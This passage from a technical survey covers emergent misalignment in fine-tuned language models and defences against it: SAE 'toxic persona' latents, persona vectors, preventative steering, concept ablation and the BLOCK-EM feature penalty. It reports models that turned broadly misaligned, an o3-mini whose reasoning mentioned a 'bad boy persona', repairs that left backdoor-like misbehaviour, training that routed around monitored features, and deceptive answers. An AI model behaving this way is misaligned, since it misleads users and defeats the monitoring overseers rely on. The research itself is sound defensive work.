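Wang and colleagues at OpenAI first showed that fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

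They then looked for what had changed inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million latents that they had trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. This left 1,000 candidates, many of which could have been side effects. To test which ones affected misalignment, they added a latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether misalignment appeared, and subtracted it in the fine-tuned models to see whether misalignment fell. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

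Ten latents stood out. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others related to sarcasm, including one that was active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

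This suggests how narrow fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour more broadly. A model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them unpleasant. Strengthening one of those characters makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so training strengthens it, and the model also starts to show the character's other behaviour. Experiments with reinforcement learning fit this account. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers, even though it received only a score and had no misaligned text to imitate. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

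Nadaf's experiments support the idea that the structure exists before fine-tuning. He had an unmodified Qwen model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The answers were identical, so any difference in the activations had to come from who was supposed to be speaking. Across four unrelated subjects, those differences lay in much the same few directions, with an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. When he injected the shared directions into the unmodified model, as many as 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that steering vectors taken from models fine-tuned on insecure code produced more misalignment than the fine-tuning itself, while vectors from models trained on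 secure code had no comparable effect.

Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning involves several traits, which steering can affect separately. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did increase factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test above the starting level, but between 20.8% and 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned.

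The features can also be used to detect misalignment. In the models Wang and colleagues examined, the change in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the behavioural test did not yet detect misalignment. Misaligned behaviour appeared at about 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

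However, this was a relatively easy audit, as the researchers point out. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief. They also ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, so an auditor might have spotted them by reading what each stood for. It is an open question whether an auditor could have known they mattered without testing the resulting behaviour.

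### The dispute over how general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, make the strongest case that the danger has been exaggerated. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, training one version of each on secure code and another on insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure-code version did significantly worse than the secure-code version when completing 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about how it would react to a betrayal. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard with both random seeds. Three others met it with one seed.

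Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model as it trained. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last copy without significant misalignment had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached that stage by step 8 of 40. Stopping early would have avoided misalignment in most of these runs with little loss in task performance. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't offer intermediate copies, but lowering the learning rate for GPT-4o removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

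The title claims more than the results support. When the researchers trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and early stopping never avoided this while keeping at least 90% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between bad medical advice and a benchmark that asks about harm and safety. That explanation is fair, but it means early stopping works best where the effect is weakest. A model that shows no misalignment on a test may also still have the disposition. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

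Other studies have found the effect in smaller models too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models became misaligned on each of three bad-advice datasets, whatever text about AI they had seen in pretraining. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, on 13 training sets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, only on prompts outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and expressed each change as

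$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

where $r$ is how often the model misbehaved before fine-tuning and $r'$ how often it did so afterwards. A rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.5, because it uses up half of the room that was left. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. Neither extreme is easy to interpret. The Ministral model also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, which may account for part of its score. The adapters reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of the 64 layers in the Qwen model, so the fine-tuning may simply have had less grip on it.

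Most of the disagreement between these findings seems to come from the training data. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models averaged 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, which is about what Schreiber and Goldstein would predict for models of that size. Fine-tuning on bad advice does far more damage, so a study that uses only insecure code will make small models look safer than they are. Even the 0.00 is misleading, because insecure code still produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, which the eight questions did not pick up.

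Rao and colleagues raise a different doubt, about the data used in experiments on reversing the effect. Wang and colleagues found that 35 short training steps on secure code removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misalignment, and that correct health advice worked almost as well. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover within 40 examples and to resist becoming misaligned a second time, but they then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, and they concluded that the length difference explained most of the apparent rapid recovery.

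They reproduced the original misalignment, so the "mirage" in their title refers mostly to the repair. They used only one model, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a quick repair after training, and to look for ways to prevent the disposition from forming.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Finding the toxic persona latent took an SAE with millions of features and a model that had already gone wrong. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a cheaper route in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which starts from the name of a trait. To build a vector for "evil", they give a model a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt telling it to be evil and once with one telling it to be helpful. A second model checks that the answers really do differ in this way. The persona vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations:

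$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h_\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h_\ell(x)$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait, $D^-$ the set that do not, and $h_\ell(x)$ the activation averaged over the tokens of answer $x$. Averaging over many questions removes most of what is specific to any one of them. (Lu and colleagues have since identified a direction for a model's default assistant character, the Assistant Axis.)

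Subtracting the vector whenever the model runs is the obvious way to use it. This can work well, but it leaves the disposition in the weights, and subtracting too strongly can make the text less coherent. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that subtracting a hallucination vector from Llama-3.1-8B at the highest strength reduced the average coherence score to 40%.

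*Preventative steering* does the reverse. It adds the unwanted vector, and does so during fine-tuning:

1. Before fine-tuning, researchers compute the vector $v$ from the original model.
2. At every training step they replace the activation $h$ at the chosen layer with $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and train on the new data as usual.
3. When training is over they stop adding the vector, and use the model without it.

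Adding an "evil" vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning can help keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose, as a simplification, that the bad training answers are most probable when the activation has a component of 5 along the evil direction, and that the original model produces 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produced 5. If the researchers add 5 themselves, the training data doesn't push the weights in that direction, so the component returns to 0 when the vector is removed. If they added 8, training would change the weights to produce −3, and the finished model would lean away from the trait.

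Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using an evil vector with $\alpha=5$ and four training sets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. It reduced misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 96.6%. After training on the medical data, for example, 0.17% of answers were misaligned, compared with 19.75% without a defence. The steered model's answers were also more coherent than those of the undefended model. Computing the vector took less than an hour on one GPU.

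The method did not make ordinary supervised learning worse. Kaczér and colleagues trained models to answer questions in Faroese, a language the models had hardly seen. The steered model got 48.8% right, compared with 41.6% after normal fine-tuning.

Steering during reinforcement learning, however, kept the model from learning its task. Without steering, training a smaller Qwen model on school mathematics raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added at $\alpha=1$, accuracy did not improve, and at $\alpha=5$ it fell to 38.3%. A likely reason is that in supervised fine-tuning the answers come from a dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own attempts while the vector distorts its activations. This is a serious limitation because the misalignment that follows reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning.

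Tang and colleagues looked for side effects that general ability tests would miss. They fine-tuned three open models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%, and applied preventative steering at a range of strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the strength increased. Steering reduced the traits only partly. At the highest strength, hallucination was still 70% or more on every model, and sycophancy ranged from 27.9% to 76.4%.

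Steering also had unintended effects on the models' refusals. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench on the smaller Qwen model fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. But fine-tuning on the hallucination data had badly damaged the model's refusals, and the steering may only have undone that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama the HarmBench rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and on the larger Qwen model compliance with a different set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but the large ones show that a vector for one trait can affect other behaviour.

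Tang and colleagues trained directly on the trait they were trying to suppress, while Kaczér and colleagues mostly measured whether misbehaviour spread to other subjects. This may explain why preventative steering looks so much weaker in the first study. It seems better at keeping misbehaviour within the trained subject than at stopping a model from learning it, though even the containment was not clean. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, the model still wrote insecure code about as often as it did without steering, but it gave far less of the bad legal advice it had been trained on.

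### Removing a concept during training

In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), Casademunt and colleagues (2025) remove the unwanted directions instead of adding them. They decompose the model's activations into features, and people inspect these to decide which represent something undesirable. During fine-tuning, the method subtracts each activation's component along those directions, the same operation an attacker can use to delete a model's refusal direction. The weights' output along a deleted direction doesn't affect the training loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor strengthening that direction. The finished model runs without the deletion.

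Schreiber and Goldstein summarise the result as roughly a tenfold reduction in emergent misalignment on two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. They say CAFT balances safety and task performance better than their own early stopping, but point out that someone has to train or obtain a feature decomposition for each model and interpret the features.

Nadaf did something close to this with his persona directions, which he had computed before any fine-tuning and without human inspection of features. Deleting them from the activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. Removing the persona directions from the weight updates instead of the activations barely changed the misalignment rate. Three attempts to remove the disposition by editing the finished weights also failed.

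The defence that achieved the perfect score also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, which was giving bad medical advice. A developer may have a legitimate use for such a skill. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that writes convincing wrong advice to test medical students but must still be truthful when it grades their answers. A defence that blocks the skill along with the broad misalignment would be no use in that case.

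### Comparing the defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with several other defences that a company could build into its fine-tuning service. Two of them penalise changes to the model in general. A *KL penalty* keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original ones. LDIFS does the same for activations by adding the squared distance between the old and new ones to the loss, similar to the retain loss in representation rerouting. *Inoculation prompting* resembles preventative steering but uses text. The company trains the model with a system prompt that describes it as an evil, malicious assistant, then removes the prompt after training.

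The remaining defences mix ordinary good answers into the training data, adding 5% to its size. The simplest version picks these at random from a general collection. A refined version chooses the examples that a misaligned model finds hardest to predict. Let $L_{\text{good}}$ be the original model's average loss per token on an example, and $L_{\text{bad}}$ the average loss of several models that the researchers have deliberately misaligned. Leaving out a small constant that steadies the fraction, each example gets the score

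$$s=\frac{L_{\text{bad}}-L_{\text{good}}}{L_{\text{good}}}$$

An answer with a loss of 1.0 on the original model and 1.5 on the misaligned ones scores 0.5. Training on high-scoring examples penalizes a bad persona, because that persona predicts them poorly. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

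The table below gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four harmful training sets. The last column shows whether the model still learned the narrow task it was trained on.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Misaligned answers within the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
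| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random good answers | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Selected good answers | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |

Surprisingly, LDIFS, which limits changes in a model's activations during fine-tuning, did almost nothing to prevent misalignment at the strength the researchers chose. Preventative steering also works on activations and nearly eliminated the misalignment, so knowing which direction to control appears to matter more than limiting changes in general.

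The KL penalty can stop a model from learning a task that conflicts with what it already knows, despite its good results in the table. In one exercise the researchers swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. On the versions with swapped symbols, the model reached between 30% and 38% accuracy after normal fine-tuning but never got above 1% with the KL penalty. In the Faroese exercise, the model trained with the penalty got 44.6% right, slightly more than after normal fine-tuning.

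Kaczér and colleagues judge mixing in selected good answers to be the best method overall, and they are probably right for a company that fine-tunes models on whatever its customers upload. The method kept the narrow skill and did not interfere with the arithmetic exercise, and mixing in random good answers did no harm in reinforcement learning. But models trained with the selected answers gave more than three times as many incoherent answers as models trained with preventative steering. Preventative steering has the better figures for supervised training where nobody needs the narrow behaviour. The rates come mostly from single runs, and the gap between 0.8% and 1.0% is too small to mean much.

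### A named trait, or data that reveals it

None of these defences needs a list of harmful outputs, which is an improvement on the circuit-breaker set, but most of them need some other knowledge in advance.

Preventative steering requires the name of a trait and a model that will act it out. The second requirement can be hard to meet. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so there was nothing to average. They had to extract the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model, and it worked when transferred to the original. Better safety training may therefore make it harder to obtain the vector that would protect a model.

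CAFT needs a person who can recognise dangerous features. Selecting good answers doesn't require naming a trait, but it requires several models that researchers have already misaligned, and therefore some datasets known to cause misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which penalises selected features, also starts from a misaligned copy of the model. Knowledge gained from known datasets carries over to others to some extent. To protect against insecure code, Kaczér and colleagues chose their examples using only models misaligned by medical, legal and security advice, and misaligned answers still fell from 4.0% to 0.3%.

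The KL penalty is the exception because it requires only the original model, not a trait. As a result, it sometimes limits good changes as well as bad ones. Early stopping doesn't require a trait either, but someone has to decide when to stop, using a test that can detect the misalignment.

Such a test is the hardest thing to get right. Kaczér and colleagues measured success on variants of the eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues. According to Domingues and colleagues, scores on those questions track the overall amount of misbehaviour well but account for only 28% of the variation in deception, the behaviour that shifted most in nine of their 13 training sets. A defence could therefore do very well on the eight questions and leave a model more deceptive than before. Domingues and colleagues also cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that some common fixes only hide the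 misalignment. The repaired models passed standard tests but misbehaved again when the context contained a suitable cue, so the fixes had turned misbehaviour that needed no trigger into something closer to a backdoor.

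## Penalising selected features during fine-tuning

Preventative steering needs a named trait, and a KL penalty holds back useful learning along with harmful changes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, of Carnegie Mellon University, tried to avoid both problems in *BLOCK-EM*, presented at ICML in 2026. They used experiments to identify which internal features produce misaligned answers, then added a penalty to the training loss whenever fine-tuning strengthened those features.

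BLOCK-EM closely resembles representation rerouting but targets misalignment that no user requests. Both methods compare the model in training with a frozen copy. Rerouting pushes activations away from their original values, while BLOCK-EM keeps a few selected features from moving away from theirs.

### Choosing 20 latents out of 131,000

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an existing SAE with about 131,000 latents for layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu first fine-tuned a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. They then narrowed down the latents in three steps, adapting the search that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o.

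1. *Compare the two models.* They gave both models 44 prompts from the earlier study and measured how far each latent's average activation had shifted. They kept the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.

2. *Test whether each latent affects behaviour.* They steered the original model in the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted the latent, to see whether misaligned answers became more common (induction), and the misaligned copy the opposite way, to see whether they became less common (repair). They added the two effects together and kept the best 40 latents from each group.

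3. *Rank the survivors under a limit on incoherence.* The researchers tried each latent at a range of strengths and recorded its effect at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The 20 best formed the final set.

Suppose that steering with a latent, within the limit, raises misalignment in the original model from 0% to 12% and lowers it in the misaligned copy from 40% to 28%. The latent's score is 12 + 12 = 24 points, which is also the average for the latents they chose. For the set in the main experiments, they required both effects but ranked the latents only by the reduction in the misaligned copy, and found that this made little difference.

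The steering tests are resource-intensive but proved necessary. When the researchers skipped them and penalised the 20 latents that had shifted most, misalignment fell only partly. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce it. Evidently, many features that change when a model becomes misaligned contribute little to the misbehaviour.

### A penalty on one direction of change

Let $K^+$ be the chosen latents that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall. For latent $k$ at token $t$, let $z_{t,k}$ be its activation in the model being trained and $z^{\text{base}}_{t,k}$ its activation in the frozen original. The penalty, averaged over the set $T$ of reply tokens in the training data, is

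$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_{t,k}-z^{\text{base}}_{t,k}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^{\text{base}}_{t,k}-z_{t,k}\big)^2\right]$$

If a latent in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.5 in the original model and 0.9 in the tuned model, the penalty is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. If the activation falls to 0.3 instead, the penalty is zero, because only increases are penalised for latents in $K^+$. For a latent in $K^-$, only decreases are penalised, so the rise to 0.9 adds no penalty and the fall to 0.3 adds 0.04.

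The model trains on the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus this penalty times a strength $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$$

$\lambda$ ranges from 1,000 to 100,000, but it multiplies the squares of small numbers. If a single latent rises by 0.01 at every token, the penalty is 0.0001, which adds 0.1 to the total loss at $\lambda=1{,}000$.

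The direction of each change matters. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu randomly reassigned latents between $K^+$ and $K^-$, the penalty suppressed misalignment much less. Using only one group also suppressed misalignment less than using both.

BLOCK-EM computes the penalty on the fine-tuning data itself, so a model learning to write bad financial advice has to learn this without the features that had accompanied broad misalignment.

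### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, training low-rank adapters for one epoch, or one pass through the data. They then tested the model on 29 prompts that they had not used to select latents. These prompts covered topics such as deception, power-seeking and illegal recommendations. Two language models graded each answer from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

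| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0% |
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 40% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |

At $\lambda=1{,}000$ the model stayed coherent and gave bad financial advice about as readily as it did without the penalty. At $\lambda=100{,}000$, 12% of its answers were incoherent. The graders also used this category for answers that were off-topic, satirical or absurd, so part of the fall in misalignment may come from answers that shifted from misaligned to incoherent. Even if every incoherent answer were counted as misaligned, the total would be 14.8%, well below 40%.

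Freezing layers 21 to 32 during fine-tuning improved the result. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence was about as low as in the model without a penalty. Freezing probably helped because the penalty reaches only the weights up to layer 20, and later layers can otherwise learn to work around it.

This test is unusually demanding because the model has to give harmful advice about money while remaining honest and harmless on everything else. Removing all its bad behaviour would therefore count as a failure. In most safety experiments, developers want a model to learn something useful and stay harmless, and those aims are largely compatible.

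The 20 latents also worked outside finance. The researchers reused them unchanged when they fine-tuned the model on other kinds of bad advice and on vulnerable code. Across six domains, with $\lambda=13{,}000$, misalignment fell by an average of 93% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. A model that gave the intended bad advice 80% of the time, for example, would drop to about 77%. Penalising latents found with health advice also reduced misalignment from financial advice, and the full procedure worked on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen-2.5-7B.

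Larger sets of latents may do better still. *BLOCK-EM* reports good results for a set of 42 latents, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives the relative reduction as 95%, 97% or about 98% in different places, and the change on the trained task as a gain of either 25% or 40%.

The 29 test prompts are a narrow basis for these percentages, since each prompt contributes more than three percentage points. Domingues and colleagues warn that results can be sensitive to the choice of questions and graders, which BLOCK-EM partly addresses by using separate test prompts and two judges. But the 29 prompts are not tied to a particular domain, so they would be unlikely to reveal misalignment that returns only with a cue from the training data, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes.

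### Comparison with four other defences

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, a KL penalty, and steering applied only after fine-tuning. For the last method, they tried directions from an SAE and a linear probe, and reported the better one. They ran each method at several strengths and plotted the reduction in misalignment against performance on the trained task. BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of the other four methods for a similar effect on the task.

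Independent evidence of the KL penalty's weakness here comes from an experiment on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data generated by another model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares a KL penalty with "corridor regularisation", which penalises a specific trait direction. After ordinary fine-tuning, 29.6% of a Qwen model's answers were misaligned. The targeted penalty reduced this to 6.5% without lowering accuracy on the trained task. A KL penalty strong enough to reach 9.9% lowered accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Misalignment rates varied by about five percentage points between runs, so 6.5% and 9.9% are hard to tell apart, but the difference in accuracy is large.

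How preventative steering ranks depends more on what a developer wants. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, it also reduced misbehaviour within the subject the model was trained on. BLOCK-EM's comparison counts this as damage, but a company whose customers had uploaded bad medical advice by mistake would welcome it. BLOCK-EM beat several plausible alternatives, but the comparison left out the method that Kaczér and colleagues preferred, which was to mix selected good answers into the training data. That method is the most likely to match BLOCK-EM by the comparison's own criteria.

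### Why misalignment returns

All these results come from one epoch of training, only about 92 weight updates. With longer training, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. A model trained for two epochs at $\lambda=3{,}000$ gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 latents were still under control, but the behaviour had returned without them. Someone monitoring only those latents would have concluded that the defence was working.

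Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- *Feature drift.* The SAE stays fixed while the model changes around it. A latent that once corresponded to a malicious character might come to mean something else, so the penalty would no longer act on the right feature.
- *Incomplete coverage.* The 20 latents may not cover every direction at layer 20 that can lead to misalignment, which would leave earlier layers free to use the others.
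- *Downstream bypass.* Layers 21 to 32 train only on the ordinary fine-tuning loss. They might learn to produce misaligned answers from activations that look harmless at layer 20.

To check for feature drift, the researchers measured how accurately the SAE reconstructed the model's activations. It remained accurate throughout the longer training, and earlier work suggests that SAE features often survive fine-tuning. This is fairly weak evidence against drift, because a latent's effect on behaviour could have changed even if the latents still describe the activations well.

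The evidence against downstream bypass is better. Misalignment returned even when the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, so its return does not require changes in those layers.

They also used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs, to find where a behaviour originates. In one experiment, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations for the prompt with those of the original model, one layer at a time. Patching layers before the 20th reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. In another, they patched only layer 20, but for every token the model generated. This eliminated misalignment, with no incoherent answers and a 2% refusal rate. Layers 21 to 32 still had their fine-tuned weights, so those layers alone could not produce the misaligned answers.

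Patching places the problem at or before layer 20, but it does not distinguish incomplete coverage from feature drift, since both would appear there. The researchers favour incomplete coverage mainly because a repeat of their search found 20 latents at the same layer that could still induce and repair misalignment. This search compared the original model with the one in which misalignment had returned. The new latents averaged 14 points on the steering score, compared with 24 for the original set.

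Adding newly found latents to the penalty lowered misalignment again at every penalty strength and training stage the researchers compared. But the expanded set had 100 latents, and larger sets generally suppress misalignment more. When they varied the original set from 1 to 20 latents, misalignment dropped sharply around 13. A fair control would have used 100 latents chosen without examining the model whose misalignment had returned. Incomplete coverage is still the most convincing of the three explanations, but the experiment does not show how many latents would be enough, or whether any fixed set would be.

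### Pressure from the training objective

In BLOCK-EM, the opposing pressure comes from $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, the other half of the loss, rather than from outside attackers as in rerouting. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ rewards the model for giving bad advice. If strengthening a feature outside the chosen set makes that advice more likely, the total loss falls, so training strengthens the feature. Training also searches more thoroughly than most attackers can, because each step calculates how a small change to every trainable weight would affect the loss.

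It isn't obvious why this should bring back *broad* misalignment, as the data trains the model only to give bad financial advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the trained subject, but that general misalignment achieves a lower training loss and is more stable when they perturb it. A model that the penalty keeps to the narrow behaviour can therefore still reduce its loss by becoming generally misaligned in a way the penalty does not cover.

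Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured this incentive more directly in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*. They computed a misalignment direction for Qwen2.5-32B from its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. After fine-tuning all the model's weights on each of four datasets, they measured how steeply the training loss changed as they moved the activations along that direction.

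| Training data | Size of the slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The model was more misaligned when the direction mattered more to the training loss. Misalignment was less closely related to how explicitly harmful the training answers looked. The sports advice was the most explicit of the four datasets but caused less misalignment than either the financial or the medical advice. As Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge, these results are only suggestive, because they come from four datasets, one model family and a single run for each case.

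Their steering experiment gives stronger evidence that training can counteract the intervention. They fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting the misalignment direction from its activations. This roughly doubled misalignment in the finished model, from 24.2% to 49.7%, with similar increases in all three training runs. Subtracting random directions of the same size did not increase it.

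Subtracting the unwanted direction during training backfires for the same reason that preventative steering, which adds it, works. Suppose again that the bad answers are most probable when an activation has a component of 5 along the direction, and that the original model produces 0. If researchers subtract 5 during training, the weights have to produce 10 to reach the same point. When the subtraction stops, the finished model still produces 10.

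BLOCK-EM should avoid this failure, because it penalises the increase instead of offsetting it. But the incentive remains, and training can satisfy it through other features. Deleting a direction during training falls between penalising and offsetting. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 2.0% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction. They conclude that removing a direction helps when misalignment is a shortcut to learning a task, and can backfire when the task is close to general misbehaviour, as bad medical advice seems to be.

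The number of weights trained may also matter. After training on insecure code, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with low-rank adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model with little room to change relies on an existing persona because that is easier than learning the narrow skill separately. Full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent misalignment, since training on bad medical advice still caused it in more than a fifth of answers. All the BLOCK-EM experiments used low-rank adapters, and the penalty could behave differently without them.

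*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls this "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation" because it requires no intent by the model to evade its constraints. Training simply follows whatever route still lowers the loss. The paper identifies three forms of circumvention: a concept can move to a different direction, disappear from the monitored layer, or survive in a nonlinear pattern that a linear probe cannot detect.

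In most of Fel and colleagues' experiments, a newly trained linear probe could still find the concept after the original probe had become unreliable. Similarly, the second search in BLOCK-EM found usable latents at the layer where the first set had stopped being enough. Fel and colleagues also found that the original probe mostly stayed reliable when training used its score only as a reward and did not directly adjust the activations to lower it. BLOCK-EM does adjust the activations directly, so the features it penalises are poor candidates for monitoring the finished model.

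The training pressure in the bad-advice experiments was probably stronger than it would be in ordinary use. Every training example rewarded harmful advice, whereas a company's data might contain only a few bad examples among thousands of good ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test such a mixture, so it is unclear how long the penalty would keep working with one.

### Starting from a misaligned copy

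The method starts from a misaligned copy of the model, but developers may not need a new copy for each dataset, because latents from one copy worked across several. The researchers have also released their sets of latents for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so other developers can use them without repeating the search.

However, that transfer was between datasets from the same collection, most of them bad advice, so it does not show that the same latents would help against a different kind of misalignment. Longer training also requires further searches, each of which needs a model that has relapsed and prompts that reveal the relapse. If graders mistake a model's dishonest answers for honest ones, the search has no misaligned answers to induce or repair and cannot choose the latents.

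## Deception that the model chooses

A lie can look exactly like an honest statement, whereas dangerous advice is usually recognizable, at least to an expert. Suppose an agent reports that it downloaded a file. The report is honest if the download worked, mistaken if a tool wrongly signalled success, and deceptive if the agent had seen the download fail. Representation rerouting relies on a set of texts that are harmful in almost any context. Nobody can compile such a set for deception, because the same sentence can be honest or deceptive depending on what the model takes to be true.

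Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can also change what a model believes. They say a model believes something to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict its behaviour. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false answers were not lies. A researcher who labelled them as lies would be training a detector on mislabelled examples.

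Rerouting could still work on deception if the model's activations differ when its words are the same, and they do differ, at least when a prompt asks for dishonesty. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same factual statements, as if they were its own answers, under two system prompts, one describing an honest speaker and the other a deceptive one. They trained a probe to distinguish the two prompts, and left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true.

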